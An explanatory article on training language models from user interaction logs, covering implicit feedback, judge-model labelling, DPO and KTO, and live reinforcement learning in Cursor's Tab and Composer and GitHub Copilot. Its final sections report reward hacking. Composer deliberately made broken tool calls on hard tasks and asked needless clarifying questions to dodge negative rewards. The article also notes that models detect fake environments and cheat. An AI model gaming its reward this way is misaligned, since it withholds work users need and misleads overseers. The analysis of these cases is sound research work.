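# Learning from user interaction logs: implicit feedback, Kahneman-Tversky optimisation and credit assignment

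## What interaction logs record and how models are trained on feedback

Learning from user interaction logs means improving a language model with records of how people use it. Users react to an assistant's answers by complaining, rephrasing the request, correcting a line, copying a paragraph or going on to the next task. The company behind the assistant can store these reactions with the answers and train later versions of the model on them. The practice draws on research into what clicks and reading times reveal about readers and search users, and on existing methods for training language models on human preferences.

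An interaction log is a record of what users and an assistant said and did, including clicks, edits and the assistant's calls to tools such as a code editor. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) cut a chat log into triples $(x, y, o)$, where $x$ is the conversation so far, ending with the user's latest request, $y$ is the assistant's answer, and $o$ is the user's follow-up message. A long conversation yields many triples with overlapping histories.

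A user asks a coding assistant for a function that reads dates from a text file. The assistant writes a date parser, which crashes when the user runs it. The user pastes the error message into the chat, and the assistant fixes the code. The user then writes "now add tests", the assistant writes tests, and the user leaves. The log holds three answers (the parser, the fix and the tests) but only two reactions, the pasted error and the request for tests. The user never rated anything, but most people reading the log would guess that the parser failed and the fix worked. They would have no idea whether the tests worked.

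### Explicit and implicit feedback

Explicit feedback is a judgement the user gives on purpose, such as a thumbs-up or the words "this is wrong". Implicit feedback is a judgement that someone else infers from what the user does or says next. *Implicit Feedback for Inferring User Preference* (Kelly and Teevan, 2003) surveyed the behaviours researchers had used this way, including scrolling, saving, printing, quoting, copying and editing. Implicit feedback was attractive because it required no extra effort from users, whereas asking them for ratings interrupted their work.

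In a chat, implicit feedback usually comes from the user's follow-up message. The Qwen Team, which develops Alibaba's language models, studied the logs of a coding assistant in *The Verification Horizon* (2026). The team counts a follow-up as approval if the user accepts the result and adds a new requirement, such as "now add tests", and as rejection if the user rephrases the same requirement.

Writing tools produce a different kind of signal, the user's edits. Tucker, Brantley and colleagues (2024), in *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback*, consider an employee who edits a machine-written reply to a customer complaint before sending it. The edit shows what the employee would have preferred. Code editors log even smaller actions. Alibaba Cloud describes a tool, Qoder NEXT, that predicts a programmer's next edits and records whether the programmer accepts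 the whole suggestion with the Tab key or only its first steps. The company calls pressing Tab an "explicit accept", but it is implicit by the definitions above, because the programmer presses Tab to get the code, not to grade it.

### From search clicks to chatbots that learned on the job

Implicit feedback predates web search. *Modeling Information Content Using Observable Behavior* traces it to InfoScope, a 1993 filter for internet discussion groups that recorded whether a user read or ignored a message, saved or deleted it, and posted a reply. A year later, Morita and Shinoda timed eight people reading newsgroup articles over six weeks. Kelly and Teevan report that selecting articles read for more than 20 seconds found 30% of the interesting ones, and that 70% of the selected articles were interesting. Saving or copying an article was unrelated to interest, though it seems like a stronger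 sign than reading time.

Search engines then supplied such data in bulk. In *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data* (2002), Joachims argued that clicks show which links users prefer to others, rather than how relevant each page is. When a search engine ran three ranking methods of clearly different quality, the average position of the clicked links was almost the same for all three (6.26, 6.18 and 6.04), because people click the most promising of the links they see. However, someone who clicks on links 1, 3 and 7 has probably seen link 2 and passed over it, so Joachims inferred a preference for link 3 over link 2, and for link 7 over links 2, 4, 5 and 6. He trained a ranking function on pairs like these, and after a couple of hundred examples it served one group of users better than Google did. An eye-tracking study by Joachims, Granka and colleagues, *Accurately Interpreting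 Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (2005), supported this approach. It found that clicks were "informative but biased", but that the preferences inferred from them matched human judgements reasonably well.

Researchers later turned to dialogue. In early experiments, question-answering systems learned from replies such as "Yes, that's right!". In *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*, Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019) built a "self-feeding" chatbot for small talk. At each turn, it estimated its partner's satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 1. If the estimate was above 0.5, it stored the partner's reply as an example to imitate, and if it was below 0.5, it apologised, asked what it should have said, and stored the answer. The researchers added 60,000 examples of each kind to about 131,000 from conversations between people. Adding either kind improved the chatbot, and adding both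 improved it most.

Part of this recipe depends on small talk, where both speakers have the same role and the bot can learn to say what the human says. An assistant doesn't need to learn to say user requests like "now add tests", so work on assistants treats the user's message mainly as evidence about the previous answer. Much of that work uses two public collections of conversations, which *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) compares. WildChat holds everyday conversations from people who got free access to GPT models in exchange for their logs. LMSYS-chat-1M comes from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and rank the answers.

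### Probabilities, imitation and reward

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying these along an answer $y$ gives the probability of the whole answer, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

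The policy $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over answers, and $\theta$ denotes its adjustable parameters. All the training methods here raise some of these probabilities and lower others.

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest of these methods. Developers collect good answers and adjust $\theta$ to make those answers more probable. This trains the model to imitate good answers, so developers can only leave bad ones out.

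A reward model is a second network that learns to score answers. Its usual training data are preference pairs: two answers to one prompt, one of them marked as better. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for comparisons, links the scores $r$ to the choices people make:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. If one scores a point higher, its chance is 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

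Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the policy to write answers that score well. High scores alone are a poor target, because the reward model is reliable only on text like the text it learned from. A policy that strays too far can find answers that score well and are bad, which is a form of reward hacking. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the model, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and charge the policy for moving away from it. The policy maximises

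$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The KL divergence is the average of the log-ratio $\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ over answers sampled from the policy. The log-ratio is zero when the policy and the reference model assign an answer the same probability. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalises the policy for diverging from the reference model.

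Nobody can differentiate through the act of choosing a word, so RLHF relies on the policy gradient. The model writes an answer, receives its reward, and changes its parameters in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t A_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

The advantage $A_t$ measures how much better a token turned out than expected. Training makes the token more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that many implementations treat the whole answer as a single action, so every token shares one value. If the date parser crashed because of one line, a single negative value makes the forty correct lines less probable too. Credit assignment is the problem of deciding which part of an answer or conversation earned the feedback.

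The formula also averages over answers that the current model has just written, which makes the training on-policy. Logged answers usually come from an older model or another developer's (GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 wrote those in WildChat), so learning from them is off-policy. The standard correction for this mismatch requires the probability that the original model gave each token, which public logs do not include.

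### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their method, DPO, starts from the fact that the RLHF objective has an exact solution. For any reward $r$, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

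It is the reference model with high-reward answers scaled up. The factor $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one, and computing it would mean summing over every answer anyone could write to $x$. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

So the log-ratio acts as a reward, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, and when both answers respond to the same prompt they share the same $Z(x)$, which cancels. Call the preferred answer $y_w$ and the rejected one $y_l$, and let $\rho_w$ and $\rho_l$ be their log-ratios, each measured between the policy in training and the reference model. What remains is the DPO loss:

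$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\big(\beta\rho_w - \beta\rho_l\big)$$

At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, about 0.69. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training makes the preferred answer ten times as probable and the rejected answer a tenth as probable. The term in brackets is then 0.46, and the loss falls to about 0.49. Each step raises the probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, and the change is larger for pairs that the policy still ranks the wrong way round. Rafailov and colleagues tested the method on models of up to six billion parameters and found that it matched or beat the usual RLHF algorithm at summarisation and single-turn dialogue.

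The cancellation also makes DPO poorly suited to logs, because it requires two responses to the same prompt. In the example conversation, the request for a date parser has only one response, the parser that crashed. The fix can't serve as the second because it responds to a different prompt, one that contains the error message, and so has a different $Z(x)$.

Dropping $Z(x)$ and training on lone answers does not work either, because $Z(x)$ varies between prompts and is large for those the reference model already handles well. If a prompt is so easy that every answer earns the same high reward, the best policy is the reference model itself, and every log-ratio should stay at zero, however many thumbs-up the answers collect. An unpaired label, meaning a good or bad mark on a single answer, therefore means little without a baseline. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced Kahneman-Tversky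 optimisation (KTO), a method for unpaired labels that estimates such a baseline during training.

Some logs contain pairs. Chatbot Arena shows users two answers to the same prompt. An edit in a writing tool creates a second answer to the original prompt, and Tucker and colleagues use the original and edited texts as a pair for DPO. They need to assume only that edits improve the text on average, not that they produce the best possible text.

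### What developers gain from logs, and what is missing

The obvious advantage of interaction logs is their volume. Kleine Buening and colleagues point out that running models now takes more computing power than training them, and that developers typically discard the information in the resulting conversations. The Qwen Team's logs come from one group of senior engineers at a single company, yet they yielded 125,528 sessions with 535,737 labelled rounds. A round is one user message and the assistant's full response to it. A judge model, which is a language model instructed to label text, labelled the rounds without human annotators.

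Interaction logs also record real tasks. Most training of coding agents uses problems with automatic tests, and developers rewrite or discard tasks that a test cannot check. The Qwen Team argues that this creates a gap between training and the loosely specified work people bring. Users know what they wanted, while a test writer can only guess.

By contrast, a raw log has no labels, reference answers, comparisons or rewards. Most follow-up messages do not contain a clear opinion either. In a sample of 10,000 from WildChat, *WildReward* (2026) classed about 82% as neutral, 17% as negative and 1% as positive. The Qwen Team's figures are similar, at 76.6% neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. These figures seem to conflict with the idea that a new request signals approval. However, satisfied users mostly just move on to their next request, and the Qwen Team instructed its judge model to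 prefer "neutral" when in doubt, so the judge may well class "now add tests" as neutral.

A lack of response is even harder to interpret. The user who left after receiving the tests may have run them and been satisfied, or may have given up. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) similarly notes that a user can like an answer without clicking the copy button, so a missing click is not a negative label.

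Logs do not record causes. Kelly and Teevan warned that observable behaviour need not reflect what a user intends, and an error message likewise need not reflect a mistake by the assistant. A parser may crash because the assistant wrote a bad line, because the file contained a date format the user never mentioned, or because the user's machine ran an old version of a library. The log would look the same in each case, but only the bad line is a reason to change the model.

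## Reading approval and complaint in the user's next message

Developers must interpret users' follow-up messages before training on them. A large log holds too many for people to read, so developers usually use a judge model. The Qwen Team published the full instructions for its judge in *The Verification Horizon*, so outsiders can follow its pipeline step by step.

### From a raw log to labelled rounds

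The team first removes text that could distract the judge. It deletes the assistant's reasoning and the system prompt (standing instructions that the user normally doesn't see) and replaces each tool call with a summary. It also removes text that software inserted under the user's name, such as a tool's output, so that the lines marked "User" contain only what the person typed.

The team then splits the conversation into rounds and gives all of them to the judge, Qwen 3.6 Plus. Each label describes how the user reacted to the assistant's previous round. The user has nothing to react to in the opening message, so the judge always marks it neutral, and the team excludes opening rounds from its percentages.

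A label has seven fields. Here they are for the user who ran the date parser and pasted the error message into the chat:

| Field | What the judge records | Label for the pasted error |
|---|---|---|
| Polarity | Whether the reaction was positive, neutral or negative | Negative |
| Confidence | High, medium or low | High |
| Signal type | Whether the reaction shows in the user's words, in an action or in a pattern over several rounds | Action |
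| Reason | For complaints only, one of six kinds of fault | Execution error |
| Contrastive pair | Whether the assistant then corrected the fault and the user accepted the correction | Yes |
| Fairness | Whether the reaction was reasonable | Reasonable |
| Reasoning | One to three sentences that quote the user | Quotes the error message |

The team prefers neutral labels on the principle "better to miss than to mislabel", but several rules favour negative labels. A message that mixes praise with complaint counts as negative, and so does a rhetorical question such as "Did you forget to add the index?" An error message counts against the assistant if the user got it while following the assistant's instructions, unless there is clear evidence of another cause, such as a network failure. So if the date parser crashed because of an old library that nobody mentions, the judge will count the crash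 against the assistant.

Small differences in wording can also determine whether the same wish counts as a complaint or as no signal. Suppose the assistant builds a login page with one authentication method, and the user, who had not specified one, would like another. In one of the team's worked examples, "Use session-based authentication instead" is neutral because the user is only adding a preference. But a message of the form "I don't want X, I want Y" is negative if the assistant has already built X.

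### What the labels contain

Half of the conversations in the finished data set end within three rounds, and 90% end within eight. About three quarters of the labels are neutral and only 3.5% are positive. The judge's confidence was high for 81.8% of the negative labels but only 18.7% of the neutral ones, as expected if it uses neutral when it is unsure.

Execution errors, where the assistant understood the request but the code failed, make up 56.6% of the complaints. Misunderstandings make up 21.1%. In one, the user wanted to change the text of a button in a popup, but the assistant had changed a button in a list. The rest are omissions (8.9%), actions beyond what the user asked for (6.3%), inefficiency (4.9%) and poor communication (2.1%). The judge's instructions may explain part of this ranking. When several reasons apply, the judge picks the one that comes first on a fixed list, and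 the list is in the same order as these percentages.

In four of the team's eight printed examples of positive messages, the user is approving a plan ("do it") that the assistant has not yet carried out. This is useful feedback on the plan, but the resulting code may still fail.

Most satisfied users seem not to say so. At most about 15% of conversations contain a positive label, and that assumes none has more than one. Yet the judge, which also rates each conversation as a whole, rated 32.6% as full successes. It rated 57.8% as partial successes and 8.6% as failures, and in the remaining 1.0% the user gave up on the assistant.

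### How well judges agree with people

*The Verification Horizon* reports no comparison of these labels with human ones, although the team did check two of its other judges, one for coding tasks and one for web pages, against human annotators. For the feedback judge, it offers only a consistency check, in which complaints make up 60.8% of rounds in failed conversations and 7.6% in successful ones. But the same judge produced the round labels and the overall verdict in a single response, so they were likely to agree. The team also found that training on the labels improved its models' coding, which is evidence that the labels are useful on average, though many individual labels could still be wrong.

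The best source for a direct comparison with human readers is an earlier study of general chat, *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024). The study started with 300 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M and dropped those that were offensive or not in English. About a third of the remaining 223 contained feedback, 101 pieces in all. Users rephrased their request 37 times, asked for clarification 24 times, and pointed out a mistake 31 times, explaining how to fix it in 18 of those cases. Only nine pieces were praise.

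The researchers didn't count a user simply carrying on as feedback, because they wanted feedback that a reader could find in the text itself. They still found far more feedback than in older data. A sample of 100 conversations with Hancock and colleagues' 2019 self-feeding chatbot contained only 11 pieces of feedback, although annotators had found 48 errors in those conversations. The researchers suggest that people expect more of newer models and talk to them more naturally.

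They then used Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight model, to find the feedback. It marked 134 passages, of which 58 really were feedback, a precision of 0.43. Its recall, the share of the real feedback that it found, was 0.58. When it also had to name the right kind of feedback, precision fell to 0.28 and recall to 0.38. It never confused praise with complaint, but it had difficulty telling whether a message was feedback at all. Some of its mistakes were debatable. For example, after a chatbot had explained how it worked, one user asked "Can I make you on my own computer?" The model labelled this a request for clarification, while the researchers labelled it a new question.

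Detailed instructions mattered a great deal. Without the list of categories, the model marked 693 passages, none of which matched the human annotations. Asking it for a confidence score did not help, because it gave the top score to over 96% of its findings. The Qwen judge's stated confidence does vary, but the team does not test whether its confident labels are more often correct.

Despite the errors, Don-Yehiya and colleagues ran the method on all of LMSYS-Chat-1M and collected 173,859 pieces of feedback, with about 15 complaints for each piece of praise. They don't find the imbalance surprising, because users may get a better answer by correcting a model but not by thanking it.

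More recent judges have done better in some tests. *WildReward* checked 200 WildChat messages by hand and found that its judge, gpt-oss-120b, was mostly right about which were praise or complaint. But in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, GPT-4o-mini sorted every follow-up in a set of conversations into positive, negative or no feedback, and matched the human label only 55.4% of the time.

People don't fully agree with each other either. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Two human readers reached 0.74 on that three-way choice, and the annotators of the 2024 study reached 0.65 on whether a message was feedback. No judge can match human labels much better than people match each other's. The Qwen judge may face a harder task because it works on software projects that outsiders don't know.

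### Fair and unfair complaints

The Qwen judge records the user's reaction separately from whether the user was right. Polarity depends only on the user's message, while the judge's own opinion goes into the fairness field. If the judge's reasoning about polarity contains words like "objectively", the team tells it to start again, because its opinion has affected the label. In one worked example, the assistant can't read a file because another program on the user's machine has locked it, and the user calls this ridiculous. The judge should record a negative reaction and mark it unreasonable. In another, the user glances at a function, writes "Looks fine" and moves on, but the function calls itself forever. The judge should mark this reaction as positive but unreasonable. The team tells the judge that unreasonable approval must never serve as a good example in training, and that unfair complaints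 should count for less or be discarded.

A few unfair labels can greatly reduce a reward model's accuracy. *WildReward* trained a reward model on about 186,000 labels derived from WildChat, and found 572 cases in which users had complained because a model rightly refused a harmful request. On a test of whether the reward model prefers such refusals to harmful answers, accuracy was 28.5% with those 572 labels uncorrected and 90.4% with them corrected. However, the correction also lowered accuracy from 97.0% to 72.0% on harmless requests, where the reward model should prefer a helpful answer to a refusal.

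The Qwen judge considered 98.9% of user evaluations reasonable and only about 0.8% of complaints unfair.

It is hard to know how far to trust these figures. The judge reads summaries of the tool calls and doesn't run code, so it often can't check whether a complaint is true. A judge that accepted every user's account would produce much the same numbers. The team's worked examples also label neutral messages, such as a request for a new feature, as "reasonable". If the 98.9% includes these, most of the messages it counts contain no evaluation.

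Judge models also appear to miss the problems users complain about. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had a model revise answers that had drawn complaints, once with the complaint and once without it. They kept the cases where only the revision made with the complaint fixed the problem. They then had a stronger model pick the better revision without showing it the complaint. On real conversations, it picked the fixed answer 34% of the time when a large model had written the revisions, and 54% when a small one had.

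Those two figures are rough, because a human annotator agreed only weakly (a kappa of 0.24) with the automatic check of which revisions had fixed the problem. The check was much more reliable (0.81) on answers in which the researchers had planted errors. On those answers, the judge picked the fixed version 54.6% of the time for the large model and 80.9% for the small one. When a judge misses a flaw, its verdict on whether a complaint is fair adds little, because it may reject a valid complaint or accept the complaint without finding the flaw.

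Even a fair complaint may not apply to anyone else. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the first recipe was not a bad answer for other people. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues asked a model which complaints should apply to every user with the same question, it kept 47.9% of them. The Qwen judge has no field for recording whether a complaint applies to other users.

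### When the user simply moves on

The hardest messages to label are those like "now add tests", which make a new request without commenting on the last answer. *The Verification Horizon* treats them inconsistently. The main text counts a new requirement as approval if the user has accepted the result, but under the judge's instructions, proceeding with the work "does not equate to endorsing the assistant".

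The judge may infer approval if the message shows that the user accepted the result. "Based on this data structure, add a created_at field" is positive, since it builds on something the assistant wrote. "Add a 'remember me' feature" is neutral, because the user may not have looked at the previous result. "Okay, next let's test Scenario B" is also neutral, since "okay" may only mark a change of subject. By these rules, "now add tests" is neutral, but "now add tests for parse_dates" would probably be positive if the assistant had chosen that function name, even though both users may be equally happy with the fix.

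The instructions for contrastive pairs are less strict. A correction counts as accepted if the user's next message is positive, or if it is neutral and does not repeat the complaint. So "now add tests" is enough to record that the user preferred the fix to the broken parser, though not enough to label the fix as good. This is defensible, since the fix only has to be better than code that crashes. The team found 9,253 such pairs.

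Other work classifies the user's next message differently. *Improving Large Language Model Responses Using Implicit Feedback from Conversational Refinement Metrics* (Chugh, Mone and colleagues, 2025), a published technical disclosure, sorts messages into two classes. A refinement tries to repair the last answer and counts as negative, while a follow-up counts as positive because the user's goal was met. *WildReward* treats a relevant follow-up question as "positive engagement", the third of its four levels of satisfaction. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) separates new requests from both praise and renewed attempts at the same task.

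The generous reading has some basis in theory. Linguists who study conversation observe that listeners who have misunderstood something tend to stop and sort it out, and otherwise move on. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to chat logs and counted follow-ups as a sign of understanding. But a user can understand an answer and still think it is poor. One of the paper's examples of a follow-up, "Can you make it longer?", could easily be a complaint about length. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* treats a very similar request, to label the y-axis of a plot, as a sign that the first answer fell short.

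Applied to the example conversation, these schemes all treat the pasted error as a sign of trouble, but they disagree about the fix:

| Scheme | Pasted error (about the parser) | "Now add tests" (about the fix) |
|---|---|---|
| *The Verification Horizon*, main text | Negative | Positive |
| *The Verification Horizon*, judge's instructions | Negative | Neutral |
| Chugh and colleagues | Refinement, negative | Follow-up, positive |
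| *WildReward* | Error correction, level 2 of 4 | Positive engagement, level 3 of 4, or neutral if the judge is unsure |
| *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* | New attempt with feedback | New request |
| Don-Yehiya and colleagues, 2024 | Negative | No feedback |
| Shaikh and colleagues | Repair of a misunderstanding | Follow-up, a sign of understanding |

The strict reading of this conversation yields one bad answer and no good ones, while the generous reading yields one of each. The difference is large over a whole log. If one in ten neutral rounds in the Qwen data came from a satisfied user, counting those rounds as approval would raise the share of positive labels from 3.5% to about 11%.

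The strict reading is safer for labelling single answers. If the judge misses a satisfied user, the developer loses one good example out of a very large log, but if it mistakes a resigned user for a satisfied one, the model learns to repeat a failure. Developers also have little evidence about how often people who move on are satisfied. Morita and Shinoda could compare their newsgroup readers' reading times with the readers' ratings of interest, but a chat log contains no such ratings.

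*WildReward* offers a compromise, which is to count a neutral message as approval if it is within two turns of a positive message and on a similar topic. The researchers relabelled about 12,310 neutral messages as positive this way. They read 20 of them and agreed with 90% of the new labels, which is encouraging but a very small check. Adding the new labels raised the reward model's accuracy by two percentage points on chat and on mathematics, and by 0.3 points on code.

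Pang, Roller and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, used the length and sentiment of users' later replies to estimate how good a chatbot's messages were. They found that training on some signals of this kind also produced undesirable answers. Continuing the conversation may therefore be an unreliable sign of approval even in small talk, where it is often the point.

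None of these schemes can label the tests in the example, because the user left without replying. Sometimes a later conversation provides the missing evidence. Shaikh and colleagues used the user identifiers in WildChat to look for people who left and soon came back with the same problem. Among users with several sessions, 10.7% of sessions began with the user correcting or rephrasing an instruction from the previous 30 minutes. If the user in the example opened a new chat ten minutes later and asked for the tests again, the first set had probably failed, but a judge that reads one conversation at a time would miss this evidence.

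## Rewards from clicks, edits and accepted suggestions

The user who left after receiving the tests wrote no reply for a judge model to evaluate, but the code editor could still record whether the tests remained in the project an hour later. Developers who control the application can turn such actions directly into rewards.

To get rewards from clicks, edits and accepted suggestions, developers first add instrumentation, which is code in the application that records what the user does. Each record links an answer to the context in which the model wrote it and to the user's next action. A rule assigns that action a numerical reward, which the policy gradient uses to make the answer more or less probable in that context. The developers then release the updated model and collect the next batch of records from its use.

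Microsoft's *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) distinguishes between suggestions that a programmer accepts, explicitly dismisses or ignores. It also counts how many accepted characters remain after 30 seconds and after five minutes. A rule that rewarded only acceptance would give full reward to a suggestion that the programmer deleted ten seconds later.

### Training a model to hold back

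Cursor is a code editor with AI features, which SpaceX has reportedly renamed Grok Build (Ehsan, 2026). Its Tab model tries to predict a programmer's next edit after every keystroke or cursor movement, and the programmer presses Tab to accept the prediction. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, explains how the company trains the model on whether programmers accept its predictions.

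Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, so data were plentiful. The difficulty was that wrong suggestions distract people who are typing. A more capable model can only partly solve this, because the code sometimes gives no indication of what the programmer will do next, and in those cases the model should show nothing.

One solution is a separate filter that estimates how likely the user is to accept a suggestion and blocks it if the chance is too low. Jackson and colleagues mention that Parth Thakkar found such a filter in GitHub Copilot in 2022. It used 11 inputs, including the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and it blocked anything that scored below 15%. Cursor preferred to train the Tab model itself not to make suggestions that users were unlikely to accept.

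Suppose the company wants to show a suggestion only if the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. It can set the reward at 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the average reward for showing the suggestion is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The expected reward is positive exactly when $p$ is above 0.25. A hundred suggestions with a 40% chance of acceptance gain 30 points on average from acceptances and lose 15 from rejections. A hundred with a 10% chance gain 7.5 and lose 22.5, so showing nothing scores higher. The model never has to output an estimate of $p$, although Cursor presumes it forms one internally.

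The same method works for any threshold $\tau$, with a reward of $1-\tau$ for acceptance and $-\tau$ for rejection. Choosing the threshold means deciding how many unwanted interruptions one accepted suggestion makes up for, which is three at a threshold of 25%. If acceptance earned 1 and every other outcome earned 0, showing a suggestion could never reduce the reward, so training would not discourage unwanted suggestions. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for a suggestion's size and for further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

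Each update makes the logged suggestions off-policy, so Cursor collects new ones instead of reweighting the old ones. Releasing each checkpoint (a saved version of the model) to users and gathering the data for the next step takes 1.5 to 2 hours in total.

The resulting model makes 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its accept rate is 28% higher. If the 28% is a relative increase, users accept about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). For example, users who accepted 30 out of 100 suggestions would now accept about 30 out of 79, and reject about 49 instead of 70. Fewer unwanted suggestions help users concentrate, but this does not show that the model has become better at predicting edits.

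### How the interface affects clicks

A programmer may also reject a correct suggestion because it appeared at a bad moment. Microsoft's experiments with Copilot show that changes to the editor can affect how often users dismiss suggestions. With the model unchanged, preventing ignored suggestions from reappearing cut dismissals per user by 22.4%. One new model increased dismissals by 12.2% on its own. Combined with four changes to the editor, the same model reduced them by 10.1%, although this reduction was not statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. A developer who trained directly on dismissals while redesigning the editor would give identical suggestions different rewards over time.

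Microsoft uses clicks less directly than Cursor does. During training, a language model grades each suggestion on 14 criteria, automatic checks test things like whether the code still compiles, and the suggestion either passes or fails. To calibrate the grader, the team compared its grades with programmers' recorded reactions to earlier suggestions, and had a coding agent revise the grader's instructions where the two differed. After 24 rounds, false negatives had fallen by 8.4% and false positives by 1.1%, measured on the same examples the team used for the revisions.

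This arrangement lets Microsoft train on new suggestions without first showing them to anyone. However, the grader only estimates what programmers would do, and it is unclear how well the team's other offline tests predicted live behaviour. None of the reported correlations between offline scores and live results was statistically significant after correction, but with at most ten experiments in each of two training phases, the team could easily have missed a real relationship.

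### A new version of Composer every five hours

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor extended its live training from Tab to Composer, its coding agent. Composer reads files, runs commands and edits several parts of a project, so users react to it more slowly and in more ways than to a Tab suggestion.

Developers usually train coding agents in simulated environments. Cursor argues that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person directing the agent, and live training avoids simulating either. Federico Cassano, who led research on Composer 2, described another problem with simulation in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. Models sometimes detect that an environment is fake and try tricks there to raise their reward.

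Each training cycle starts with billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current checkpoint. Cursor converts users' reactions into rewards and calculates an update to the model's weights. It then runs the updated model on benchmarks, including its own CursorBench, to check for unexpected declines. If there is no significant decline, Cursor releases the new checkpoint. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in one day.

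The short cycle keeps the data on-policy, or nearly so. Rewards from live users are still noisy, and the company needs large batches to make progress. Older data would make training even harder and increase the risk of over-optimisation, which means strengthening a behaviour after it has stopped helping. Suppose users like the agent to check with them before a large edit. Training on last month's records would keep reinforcing these checks even if the current version already asks too often, whereas new data would include users' objections.

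This speed is unusual. In June 2026, *The Verification Horizon* reported that developers of coding agents still used feedback largely offline, extracting signals from old logs for later rounds of training.

Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, in which different users receive different versions of a product. It reports these changes:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit persists in the codebase | +2.28% |
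| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (response time) | −10.3% |

The company made these measurements itself and gives no sample sizes or margins of error. The first two measures probably overlap with the rewards used in training. If so, the test is better evidence that training changed the targeted behaviour than that users got better software. Faster responses may also have reduced complaints, regardless of code quality.

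Most of Composer's feedback arrives within an hour of an edit. Cursor expects future agents to work unsupervised for longer, which would make feedback rarer but clearer, since users would be judging a finished result. However, when Cursor released Composer 2.5, it said credit assignment was becoming harder because a single attempt at a task during training can span hundreds of thousands of tokens.

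### Two ways Composer avoided a bad reward

Cursor also describes two cases of reward hacking in live training. The first involved tool calls, the formatted instructions Composer uses to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so Composer learned to write broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail and thereby avoid a negative reward.

Suppose success gets a reward of 1 and failure gets −1. A task with a 30% chance of success then has an expected reward of −0.4, so making a broken tool call, which gets zero, is better than attempting the task. Tab learned to hold back weak suggestions for the same reason, but Cursor had chosen the zero reward for that purpose, whereas Composer's was an accidental result of cleaning the data. Cursor fixed the problem by including broken tool calls as negative examples.

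In the second, subtler hack, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it did not write.

Some requests need a clarifying question, so Cursor could not simply penalise asking. For example, the assistant should ask if someone requests a date parser without mentioning that the file mixes American and European dates. But because of a flaw in the reward, Composer still had an incentive to ask questions even when it rarely edited anything. Without intervention, the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the trend while monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the editing rate, but it does not publish the new formula.

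### Whether real users are harder to fool

Cursor acknowledges that live training gives a model more opportunities for reward hacking, since every part of the system that collects and scores feedback may contain a flaw. It argues, however, that hacks are harder to get away with than in a simulation, where a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users have work to finish and are "less forgiving", so an attempted hack alerts Cursor to a flaw in the system.

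Programmers often complain about or delete a model's code when it crashes, so a reward that includes those reactions will penalise the model for code that only looks right. A fixed benchmark can't provide this correction if its tests miss the fault.

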